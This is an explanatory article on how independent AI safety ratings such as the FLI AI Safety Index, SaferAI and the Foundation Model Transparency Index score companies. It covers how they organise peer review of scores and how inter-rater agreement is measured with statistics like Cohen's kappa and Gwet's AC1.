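# Peer review of scores in independent AI safety ratings

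## Who rates AI companies on safety and what a scoring decision is

Several organisations outside the AI industry publish scores or grades for how AI companies handle the risks of the systems they build. Each rating uses a list of items, called indicators, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy or lets outsiders test a model before release. Someone gathers evidence on each company, and an assessor turns that evidence into a number or a letter, usually with the help of a rubric, a set of written rules for what evidence earns which score. Most of the results begin as one person's reading of a company document, even though they look like measurements, so their quality depends partly on who checks that reading and how.

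### The main ratings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broad rating about twice a year. The fourth edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. Seven outside experts read evidence that FLI staff have collected and give letter grades for whole domains on the American scale, where an A+ counts as 4.3 and an F as 0. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66) and Mistral last with an F (0.33).

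SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers set out how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework. The central commitment is usually that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces these policies back to 2023 and lists other usual parts, including a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and rules for revising the policy. A California law, SB 53, now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

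*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI from 0 to 100% on 65 indicators, which SaferAI calls criteria. Totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

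Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could in principle score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the December edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney each got 14, and the mean was 41. A typical indicator concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect training text from the internet. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic names its crawler and explains how website owners can block it, as the indicator requires. Anthropic did not get the point for the indicator on using customers' data in training.

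AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, also gives percentages and looks at many practices besides frameworks. Its last update, in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind.

### From a sentence in a document to a published number

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least qualitatively, for all risks. Risk tolerance is the maximum risk the company is willing to accept. The company's framework must state this maximum clearly and explicitly for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The maximum can be a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage, or a scenario described in words.

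Amazon's framework, for example, does not state the maximum risk the company would accept. The closest it comes is a set of "critical capability thresholds", which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it "could cause severe public safety risks". One describes a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SaferAI's assessor decided that these descriptions imply a risk tolerance without stating one, and gave a score of 25%. The published entry includes the score, the supporting quotations, the reasoning, and advice to Amazon to state the maximum explicitly, ideally as a probability and a severity.

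The assessor chose from seven steps. The table lists them in shortened form, with the companies that Stelling and colleagues placed on each step for this criterion.

| Score | What the step means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned at all | none |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, almost no detail | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Naver, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Partially addressed, details sparse | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft |
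| 50% | Moderately addressed, important gaps remain | OpenAI, xAI |
| 75% | Well addressed, minor gaps remain | Meta |
| 90% | Addressed excellently and comprehensively | none |
| 100% | Highest possible standard | none |

Amazon's 25% on this criterion feeds into its total through a series of weighted averages. The criterion counts for a third of a group of three. Amazon scored 0% on the other two, which require numerical tolerances, so it scored 8% for the group. The group makes up 80% of a section on setting a risk tolerance. Amazon scored 0% on the remaining 20%, so its section score is 7%. The section makes up 35% of the risk analysis and evaluation dimension. Amazon scored 22% on the other 65%, which brings its dimension score to 16%. SaferAI then averages four dimensions equally. Amazon scored 11%, 23% and 22% on the other three, so its published total is 18%.

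The four weights multiply to about 0.023 (0.33 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25), so the score of 25% on this criterion adds roughly 0.6 points to Amazon's total. If the assessor had chosen 50%, the total would have been about 0.6 points higher.

### Where judgment enters

Before using the rating scale, an assessor has to decide which documents count. SaferAI now reads only frameworks, although its first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had made public. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. If Anthropic's current framework omits the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether the company still does it, and under SaferAI's present rule Anthropic gets no credit for it. Assessors can also miss material in the documents they have chosen. Stanford CRFM had to gather the information on six companies itself, and for those companies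 it added an AI agent to look for material its team had overlooked.

The assessor then has to decide what score a passage deserves. Google DeepMind and Amazon both tie their capability thresholds to severe harm without defining the term, but Google DeepMind got 10% and Amazon got 25%. The recorded reason is that Google DeepMind also declines to set any criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. Another careful reader might still have given the two companies the same score.

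Much of the wording in these frameworks is deliberately loose. Companies write that they "may consider" a measure, or will take it "as appropriate". xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". Under SaferAI's rule, such language scores lower than a firm commitment, but the assessor decides how much lower.

The choice between 25% and 50% is the hardest to pin down because it depends on whether a company has addressed something "partially" or "moderately". Stelling and colleagues concede that this boundary is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. Their own entries for Amazon show this. On the coverage of known risks, the assessor wrote that Amazon had partially addressed the criterion and gave 25%. On the standard that safeguards against misuse must reach, the reasoning opens with the same words,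 but the score is 50%. The steps are also uneven, so a one-step disagreement changes a company's score on the criterion by 10 or 15 points near the bottom of the scale and by 25 in the middle.

Choosing weights is also a judgment. SaferAI set its weights by how important it thinks each criterion is, while the Future of Life Institute fixes no weights within a domain and lets each reviewer emphasise what seems most critical. Different weights can change the order of companies with close scores. SaferAI gives Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, but Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, the dimension for actual safeguards, with 27% against 20%. If that dimension counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 21.6% to 21.0% with the same underlying scores.

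### Who reads the scores, and why small gaps count

Stelling and colleagues' intended audience is regulators, investors, campaigners and firms that build products on other companies' models. For corporate buyers, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats the FLI grades as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves, but warns that they do not certify how safely any one model performs. The rated companies also seem to pay attention. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside them, though he is not a neutral source on this.

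Most of these readers see only a grade or a rank, without the decimals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the companies in fourth to sixth place were within 0.07 points of one another. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, which lowered its grade because a C+ starts at 2.3.

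One reviewer can change a company's score by as much as the gap between two companies. In July 2026, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. Suppose five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company from D to D+, a step of 0.3. The domain average would rise by 0.06 and the overall score, an average of six domains, by 0.01, which equals the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The last digit of SaferAI's totals also deserves caution, because Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic's total as 34% in one table and 35% in another.

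### Agreement, consistency and validity

Because scores depend heavily on how individual assessors interpret the evidence, raters involve other people before they publish. Peer review of scores means any check of an assessor's scores by another qualified person before publication. It does not include a journal's refereeing of a manuscript. At SaferAI, colleagues review the scores, while FLI averages its panel's grades. Such procedures can improve a rating in more than one way, and a rating can be sound in one respect but poor in another.

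Suppose two assessors separately score a dozen company frameworks, several of which contain the same sentence saying that the company "may consider" pausing development of a dangerous model. One assessor always gives that sentence 25%, and the other always gives it 50%. Inter-rater agreement, which is how closely assessors' separate scores for the same items match, is poor. Yet if the organisation publishes the average, every company that wrote the sentence gets the same score, 37.5%, which may be fair for a partial commitment.

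Now suppose that both assessors give the sentence 25% in March. In September, having grown more lenient, they both give 50% to an identical sentence from a company added late. They agree each time, and the rubric could support either score, but the second company gets 25 points more only because it was scored later. This is a failure of consistency, which requires that similar evidence get similar scores across assessors, companies and editions.

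Such a failure is hard to identify in real ratings. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) contains July 2025 scores on the risk-tolerance criterion, which then required a definition covering "most" risks and now requires one covering all. Meta and xAI each scored 90%. In the later SaferAI ratings, Meta has 75% and xAI 50%, while the scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are unchanged. The stricter wording could explain both drops, particularly xAI's, because xAI defines no tolerance for loss of control over a model. But xAI also replaced its draft framework with a final version in August 2025, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a drop came from a change in the rule, the document or the assessor's standards.

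A score is valid if it measures what people say it measures. Two assessors might agree that a company's written promise to publish its test results deserves 75%, and give 75% to every company that makes the same promise. Those scores are a sound measure of what companies have put in writing, but may be badly wrong as a measure of how they behave. For example, xAI made such a commitment and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results. Stelling and colleagues use this case to warn that their own method may overrate companies that promise a lot but do little of it.

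Mistral's complaint about the FLI index also concerns validity. The company releases its models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach, even though open weights let customers build the safety controls their own setting requires. Closer agreement among the seven reviewers would not settle this dispute, because it is about what the index should measure.

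## How ratings organise the checking of scores

A rating organisation that wants a second opinion on its scores has to decide who gives it, what the reviewer sees before giving it, how the reviewer and the original scorer settle disagreements, and how much of this to tell readers. SaferAI, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute have each made these decisions differently. A different procedure can change the published score even if both people's opinions stay the same.

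### SaferAI: reviewers who see the score

SaferAI uses sequential review, in which a reviewer who can see the first assessor's scores and reasons checks them. Stelling and colleagues divided the first pass of 780 scores (12 companies on 65 criteria) by dimension. One researcher scored every company on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and wrote down the reasons. Another did the same for risk governance. Two more people then read all the entries to check whether the scorers had treated companies consistently and whether their reasons were sound. The group kept revising "until disagreements were minimal", and reports little substantial disagreement.

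Each entry quotes the company's framework, so a reviewer can check a score against the text fairly quickly. A reviewer can also compare the twelve entries for one criterion. For example, one criterion concerns a policy of pausing development when a company cannot put the required safeguards in place. Meta scores 75% on it, Anthropic and xAI score 50%, and six companies (OpenAI, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic) score 25%. A reviewer can ask whether the six really made equally weak commitments, and whether Meta's is three times as good. A scorer who works through one company at a time could easily overlook these questions.

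The stopping rule is loose because "minimal" disagreement has no numerical threshold. Some disagreements may therefore remain in the published scores, and readers cannot tell which. SaferAI publishes the finished entries, but not the first-round scores or the number that reviewers changed.

Such a count would be useful, but it would not measure inter-rater agreement, because the reviewers never scored the frameworks separately. A reviewer who would have given a passage 50% may accept a 25% because the reasons for it are defensible. The log would then contain no disagreement, even though two people scoring separately would have given different scores. This may well have happened, because the line between 25% and 50% is hard to draw. Low disagreement at the review stage is therefore weak evidence that two people scoring independently would have reached the same scores.

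One clear advantage of dividing the work by dimension is that the same researcher scores all twelve companies on any given criterion. Assessors differ in severity, meaning that some consistently score lower or higher than others on the same evidence. If SaferAI had given six companies to each researcher, any difference in severity would have directly affected the ranking.

The drawback is that nobody can separate how strict the governance scorer was from the actual state of governance in the industry. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would get 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the governance scorer gave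 scores of 75% and 90% more readily than the other researcher.

The division also matters for the ranking. The table separates the two researchers' contributions for the five companies with the highest totals.

| Company | First researcher: mean of three dimensions | Second researcher: governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29.3% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32.7% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 19.7% | 38% | 24% |
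| Meta | 23.3% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 23.3% | 11% | 20% |

On the three dimensions that one person scored, OpenAI leads Anthropic by more than three points, and G42 ranks below both Meta and Google DeepMind. Governance scores lift Anthropic to first place overall and G42 to third.

A generous governance scorer would raise some companies' scores more than others, because a practice that a company does not mention gets 0% however generous the scorer is. OpenAI has five zeros among the 20 governance criteria and Anthropic has two, so Anthropic has more to gain from generosity. The two companies may really differ this much. For example, Anthropic is the only one of the twelve to document something close to a dedicated executive risk officer. But Anthropic's overall lead is small, and OpenAI would have come first if Anthropic had led by 9 points on governance instead of 14.

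### The transparency index: two separate scores

In double scoring, two assessors score the same item separately and then compare their scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has used this method since its first edition in 2023, when Stanford CRFM scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 1,000 company-indicator pairs, two researchers separately recorded a 0 or a 1, the web pages they relied on, and a written argument for why the evidence did or did not meet the indicator's definition. They then checked their scores for errors, discussed every disagreement until they agreed, and merged their sources and arguments into one record.

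Stanford CRFM found that these differences generally arose because one researcher had overlooked a relevant document or because the two had read the fine print of an indicator differently. Reconciliation, the discussion in which assessors who disagreed settle on one score, is much easier when the cause is an overlooked document. If a company states the size of its training data on a page that only one researcher opened, showing the other researcher the page resolves the disagreement. If the page gives the size as "several trillion tokens" and the two disagree about whether that is precise enough, they have to agree on a rule and apply it to the other nine companies as well.

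Stanford CRFM chose a yes-or-no format to simplify scoring, reduce subjectivity and keep indicators from overlapping, and accepted that it loses information. The format also rules out compromise when two scorers disagree. On a scale like SaferAI's, scorers who chose 25% and 75% can settle on 50% without either changing their mind, but when the only scores are 0 and 1, one has to accept the other's score.

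In 2023 the researchers searched the web themselves, and what they found was sometimes only indirectly related to the indicator. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the scorers instead read reports in which fourteen companies addressed each indicator directly. The team expected this to leave less room for subjective scoring, but the two scorers still differed on about one pair in seven, as they had the year before. The team also said future editions might use scorers from outside the research group to make the results easier to reproduce.

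Team members also did the scoring a year later, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index covered thirteen companies, seven of which wrote their own reports. The team wrote the reports for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), so it both collected and judged the evidence for those companies. Two members separately scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs, making 2,600 judgments before any discussion. This workload is the main drawback of double scoring, and it helps explain why a small organisation might prefer a reviewer who reads finished entries.

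After reconciliation, Wan and colleagues sent each company a report with its disclosures, its initial scores and the reasons for those scores. Companies had a week for a first reply, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. This is again sequential review, this time with the company as the reviewer. The company knows the facts best, but it has a strong incentive to contest a mistaken 0 and to keep quiet about a mistaken 1.

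In 2023 a company could contest a score only with information that was public by 15 September, so a change from 0 to 1 meant that the researchers had missed or misread something. Since 2024 companies have also been able to disclose new facts during this exchange, so a 0 can become a 1 even if the researchers made no mistake.

Companies can be treated unequally even when two people score each one. Two scorers can agree in July that one company earns a point, then agree in August that another company with almost identical disclosures does not. Wan and colleagues changed a small number of scores late in the process to apply a criterion the same way to every company. The risk is greater when different pairs score different companies, because a lenient pair favours the companies it scores.

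For every indicator, readers of the index can look up the company's disclosure, the score and the reasons for the score. Since 2024 the reports have also marked cases where a company disclosed something useful but not enough to earn the point. The team also publishes how often the two scorers initially agreed, which neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute does.

### Disagreements as a reason to rewrite the criteria

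Scorers can also treat a disagreement as a sign that a criterion needs work. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the companies had publicly disclosed, by the end of 2024, about keeping these commitments. The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded directly from the White House text. This kept the indicators faithful to what the companies had signed, but also carried over the text's vagueness. For example, one indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products.

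In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the four authors separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They matched on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they agreed. They name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreements, along with the uneven detail of the companies' documents.

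The authors wrote more specific criteria as disagreements came up. For example, to meet the criterion for empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to explicitly identify such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection met that standard.

Other indicators needed similar rulings. All sixteen companies take part in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency set up, and membership could arguably count as sharing information with the government. The authors decided that the information has to be non-public, so only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point. On protecting children, they credited constructive steps even when a company also does something that works against the goal. Meta therefore got the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although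 end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A different team could reasonably have ruled the other way, but the authors publish their criteria and a justification for every score, so readers can at least see what they decided.

When scorers change a criterion during scoring, they have to recheck every company on that indicator. A change prompted by a disagreement about one company also applies to companies they agreed on, perhaps because both had read the old wording in the same loose way. Discussing only the 117 disputed pairs would miss those cases. The two scorers were also still working out the criteria when they reached the 75.6% agreement rate, so two other people starting with the finished criteria might agree more often.

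An earlier review, hosted by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, shows why the exact description of a procedure matters. On 27 October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety, the British government published 42 recommended practices for AI developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day. Fifteen people compared the policies with the practices, giving 2 points if a company met a practice, 1 if it maybe did and 0 if it did not. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues write in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* that all scores were "independently assigned and checked by at least two separate people". This could mean that two people scored each item separately, or that one person scored it and another checked the score, which is a weaker test of agreement.

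The group took inspiration from structured expert elicitation, a family of methods in which people typically judge alone, discuss, judge again and then have their answers combined. The review was quick, and its totals were sensitive to single judgments. Each company could score at most 84 points, so one point is worth 1.2 percentage points. OpenAI's 74% was one point short of the 75% that Google DeepMind and Microsoft got, so a single "maybe" in place of a "no" would have closed the gap. Some scorers stayed anonymous, but the group put its whole scoring spreadsheet online, and readers can enter their own scores and see how the totals change.

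### The Future of Life Institute: an averaged panel

The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades without reconciling them. On 3 June 2026 it sent its seven expert reviewers the same sheets of evidence, arranged by domain, indicator and company, together with the companies' answers to its survey. Each reviewer graded only the domains closest to their own field. The sheets contained a grading scale with absolute standards, so that reviewers would not just rank the companies against one another. They also listed relevant laws and codes, but only as background, and reviewers could decide how much weight to give them.

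In describing its method, the institute mentions no discussion between panellists before or after grading. They don't need to agree, because their grades are averaged, so a B and a D make a C. This keeps their opinions separate, but it also means that if one reviewer overlooks a company's whistleblowing policy, no colleague points it out. With five people grading that domain, the mistaken grade counts for a fifth of the result.

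Reviewers can also apply different rules to the same evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have disclosed little about how employees can report concerns. According to the Future of Life Institute, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reported incidents of retaliation either. A rubric or a meeting could settle whether nondisclosure should count against a company, and the same rule would then apply to all nine. Averaging the reviewers' scores combines the different rules instead. All three companies got an F for governance, so the difference probably did little harm this time.

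The lack of fixed weights makes disagreements harder to interpret. Two reviewers might agree that Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy and that it actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. If one cares mostly about the policy and the other mostly about the conduct, they could still end up a full grade apart. Only their written comments would show why, and reviewers did not have to justify each grade.

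Stelling and colleagues have criticised expert panels for relying on undocumented judgment calls, which make it hard for companies to know how to improve and for other researchers to check the results. The Future of Life Institute itself acknowledges a tension between giving experts discretion and keeping grades consistent across panellists and domains. The case for discretion is strongest when the question is broad. For example, it would be difficult to write a checklist that settles whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling AI systems more capable than people, and an attempt to do so might reward the companies that write the longest documents.

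The institute publishes overall scores to two decimals, a letter grade for each domain and a selection of reviewers' remarks, but it keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but it hides how much they disagreed. Five reviewers could average 2.0 by all giving a C, or by giving two As, one C and two Fs. Readers also cannot recompute the overall score, because they see only a letter for each domain. Anthropic's six domain grades, for example, are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to about 2.9, and its published score is 2.66.

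In principle, the institute has better data than SaferAI on how harshly each reviewer grades. Several people grade the same companies on the same evidence, so the institute could work out who is harsh and who is lenient and correct for the difference. This would be useful because different people grade different domains. Existential safety, the domain about controlling far more capable future systems, has the lowest grades, with nothing above a D+. The reviewers gave substantive reasons, such as the lack of any explicit safety strategy even at the leading companies. But if the harshest reviewers graded that domain, their harshness would explain some of the gap between it and the other domains.

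A change in the panel's membership can have a similar effect from one edition to the next. One new member joined for July 2026. If four people had been grading every domain and the newcomer graded 0.15 points lower than the others on average, every overall score would fall by 0.03, as much as OpenAI's fell between the last two editions.

### One clause under three procedures

Suppose a company's framework contains this invented clause: "Where we consider it useful, we will invite independent experts to comment on our safety evaluations." The assessors have to score the company's involvement of external auditors, a SaferAI criterion that makes up 2.5% of the total. Ana would give 10%, because the company promises nothing and a comment is not an audit. Ben would give 50%, because the clause refers to independent outsiders and specifies what they would look at. Both scores in the table use SaferAI's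 scale, so that only the procedure differs.

| Procedure | What happens | Published score | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential review | Ana scores first. Ben reads her reasons, finds them defensible and lets the score stand. | 10% | Ana's reasons, but not that Ben would have scored higher |
| Double scoring | Each scores alone. They compare, and agree that an optional invitation deserves a little credit. | 25% | The agreed reasons, and one more disagreement in the overall count |
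| Averaged panel | Each scores alone, and the organisation takes the mean. | 30% | Neither opinion, if individual scores stay confidential |

The difference between 10% and 30% would change the company's SaferAI total by half a point. Under sequential review, the score also depends on who goes first. If Ben had scored and Ana had reviewed, his 50% might have survived review for the same reason her 10% did, and the company's total would have been a full point higher. Double scoring removes that effect, but the result then depends on their discussion, and Ben might have insisted on 50%. The average of 30% does not depend on who speaks first or argues better, but neither of them believes it is the right score, and it is not on SaferAI's scale.

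The organisations' actual scales would change these results again. On a yes-or-no indicator in the transparency index, Ana would give 0 and Ben would give 1, and they could not compromise at 25%. The company could then reply with the names of experts it had already invited, and might gain the point after all. On the Future of Life Institute's panel, the clause would be one sentence in the evidence for a whole domain. If Ana gave the domain a D and Ben gave it a C, the average would be 1.5, a D+, and nobody could trace the grade back to the clause.

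Suppose that nine companies copy the clause word for word. With Ana as first scorer and Ben as a tolerant reviewer, all nine would get 10%, which is perhaps harsh but equal. Under double scoring, all nine would get 25%, provided that Ana and Ben also applied their ruling to the companies they had scored before making it. The panel would give all nine 30% if both Ana and Ben graded every company. If Ana left before the next edition and nobody replaced her, all nine scores would rise to 50% even though the clause had not changed.

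## How agreement between assessors is measured

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items on which two assessors gave the same score. It is meaningful only if both recorded their scores before discussing them. Once two assessors have reconciled their differences, the percentage is 100% no matter how much their original scores differed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the best data on agreement because its team counted disputes before settling them. In 2023, the two scorers differed on 148 of 1,000 company-indicator pairs, an agreement rate of 85.2%. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* had 206 disputes over 1,400 pairs, or 85.3% agreement. In 2025, Wan and colleagues counted 138 disputes over 1,300 pairs, or 89.4% agreement.

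Two people who never opened a company document would also agree on many yes-or-no indicators, so these rates may be less impressive than they sound. In a medical example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a panel of doctors judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of doctors agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Doctors who tossed coins would have agreed on 50%. Doctors who each called a random 80% of the operations appropriate would have agreed on 68%, because both would have said "appropriate" in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and "inappropriate" in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Without knowing how often the doctors said "appropriate", nobody can tell whether the pairs in the middle of the 60% to 82.5% range did better than guessing.

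### Cohen's kappa

The usual correction for this comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. The coefficient that Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced is now called kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if both assessors scored at random, each giving each score as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

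In 2023 companies earned 37% of the available points. Two scorers who each awarded 37 points per hundred at random would both give a 1 on 13.7% of pairs (0.37 × 0.37) and both give a 0 on 39.7% (0.63 × 0.63). Pe is therefore about 0.53, and

κ = (0.852 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) = 0.68.

Random scoring would have produced disputes on 46.6% of pairs. The actual scorers had disputes on 14.8%, about 68% fewer.

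The index team reported 0.67 from the actual first-round scores. The small difference is probably because 37% is the final share of points, and both of the later steps tended to add points. Reconciliation could turn a 0 into a 1 when one scorer had overlooked a document, and the companies' objections raised the average by about one point. A first-round share of 34% or 35% would give 0.67.

The same method gives estimates for later editions, for which the team published only percentages. Companies earned 58% of the points in 2024, so kappa was about 0.70. Some of those points came from facts that companies disclosed during the process, but kappa is nearly the same for any first-round share between 44% and 58%.

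For 2025, the final average of 40.69 gives a kappa of 0.78. The first-round average was also lower that year, because companies gained an average of 9.71 points when they responded to their scores. If that gain is the average for only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, as seems likely from the arithmetic, and the other six gained nothing, the first-round average was about 35 points and kappa was 0.77. If it is the average for all thirteen, the first-round average was about 31 points and kappa was 0.75.

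| Edition | Pairs scored | Disputed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (the team's figure) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (calculated from published averages) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 (calculated from published averages) |

The agreement rate rose by 4.1 percentage points in 2025, which is too much to put down to luck, though the cause is harder to establish. If each pair were an independent trial, chance would rarely move the rate by more than about 2.5 points between editions.

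Clearer indicators are one possible explanation. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Several of the new versions specify exactly what a company must disclose. For example, the old indicator on capabilities gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which leaves a lot to the scorer's judgement. The new one requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that says others can reproduce its tests must now have published the code and prompts, and two scorers should seldom disagree about whether it has.

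The 2024 edition gives this explanation some support. Agreement barely changed that year, when companies' reports replaced web searches but the indicators stayed the same. However, the 2025 edition also covered different companies, and the team, in its third year, had more practice. Some companies disclosed so little that the right score was obvious. Midjourney and Mistral, for instance, got 0 on all 34 indicators about the data, computing power and other resources used to build their models.

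Kappa also helps in comparing studies. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' study of White House commitments, the two scorers agreed on 75.6% of pairs, somewhat below the 85.2% for the first transparency index. But when two scorers award points at similar rates on a yes-or-no scale, chance agreement is at least 50%. Kappa for the White House study was therefore probably no higher than about 0.51, compared with 0.67 for the index.

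When two assessors award points at different rates, chance agreement (Pe) is calculated from each assessor's own rate. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, works through a case in which one assessor puts 55 of 100 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40 in it. They agree on 75 subjects. Pe is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51.

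The chapter also questions whether Pe should be called chance agreement. Multiplying the two rates gives a probability of agreement only if the assessors' decisions are independent, and they are not independent when both assessors apply the same rubric to the same document. Pe is therefore a hypothetical baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result.

### When nearly every score is zero

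Suppose two assessors score 100 demanding yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has let outside auditors inspect its training data. They both say no on 90 items and disagree on the other ten. Each says yes on five of those ten, so they never both say yes on the same item.

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 0 | 5 |
| First assessor: no | 5 | 90 |

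The two assessors agree on 90% of the items. But each says yes 5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than chance would predict.

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made this problem well known among medical researchers. Safety ratings are prone to it because some practices are rare. In the 2025 transparency index, none of the thirteen companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. If one scorer had given one company a 1 on that indicator and the rest a 0, and the other scorer had given every company a 0, they would have agreed on twelve companies, but kappa would have been exactly 0. If both had given every company a 0, kappa would have been undefined, because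 calculating it would have meant dividing 0 by 0.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, by the statistician Kilem Li Gwet (2008), shows how kappa can change with the share of items that deserve a yes, even when assessors' accuracy stays the same. If two assessors each get 90% of items right and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items whatever that share is (0.9 × 0.9 when both are right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when both are wrong). By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the items deserve a yes and 0.25 if only 5% do. A rating organisation's kappa could therefore fall sharply after it added a batch of very demanding indicators, few of which deserved a yes, even though its assessors were as careful as before.

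When kappa is calculated separately for each company, it can also differ even if the scorers agree equally often. In the 2025 transparency index, xAI scored 14 and Anthropic scored 46. If the scorers had matched on 89.4% of indicators for both companies, kappa would have been about 0.56 for xAI and 0.79 for Anthropic.

Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different baseline. It starts from the idea that assessors guess only when they are unsure, and that a guess on a yes-or-no item produces agreement half the time. The share of guesses is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the scores divide. If p is the average share of yes scores, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the scores split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Half of that gives

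Pe = 2p(1 − p).

In the example with 100 items, Pe is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

An older coefficient, the G-index, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible scores, and gives 0.80. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* lists several authors who invented it independently under different names. The G-index's weakness is that it counts every score on the scale, even those assessors hardly use. On SaferAI's seven-step scale, chance agreement would be 14%, but the twelve companies received only four of the seven possible scores on the risk-tolerance criterion.

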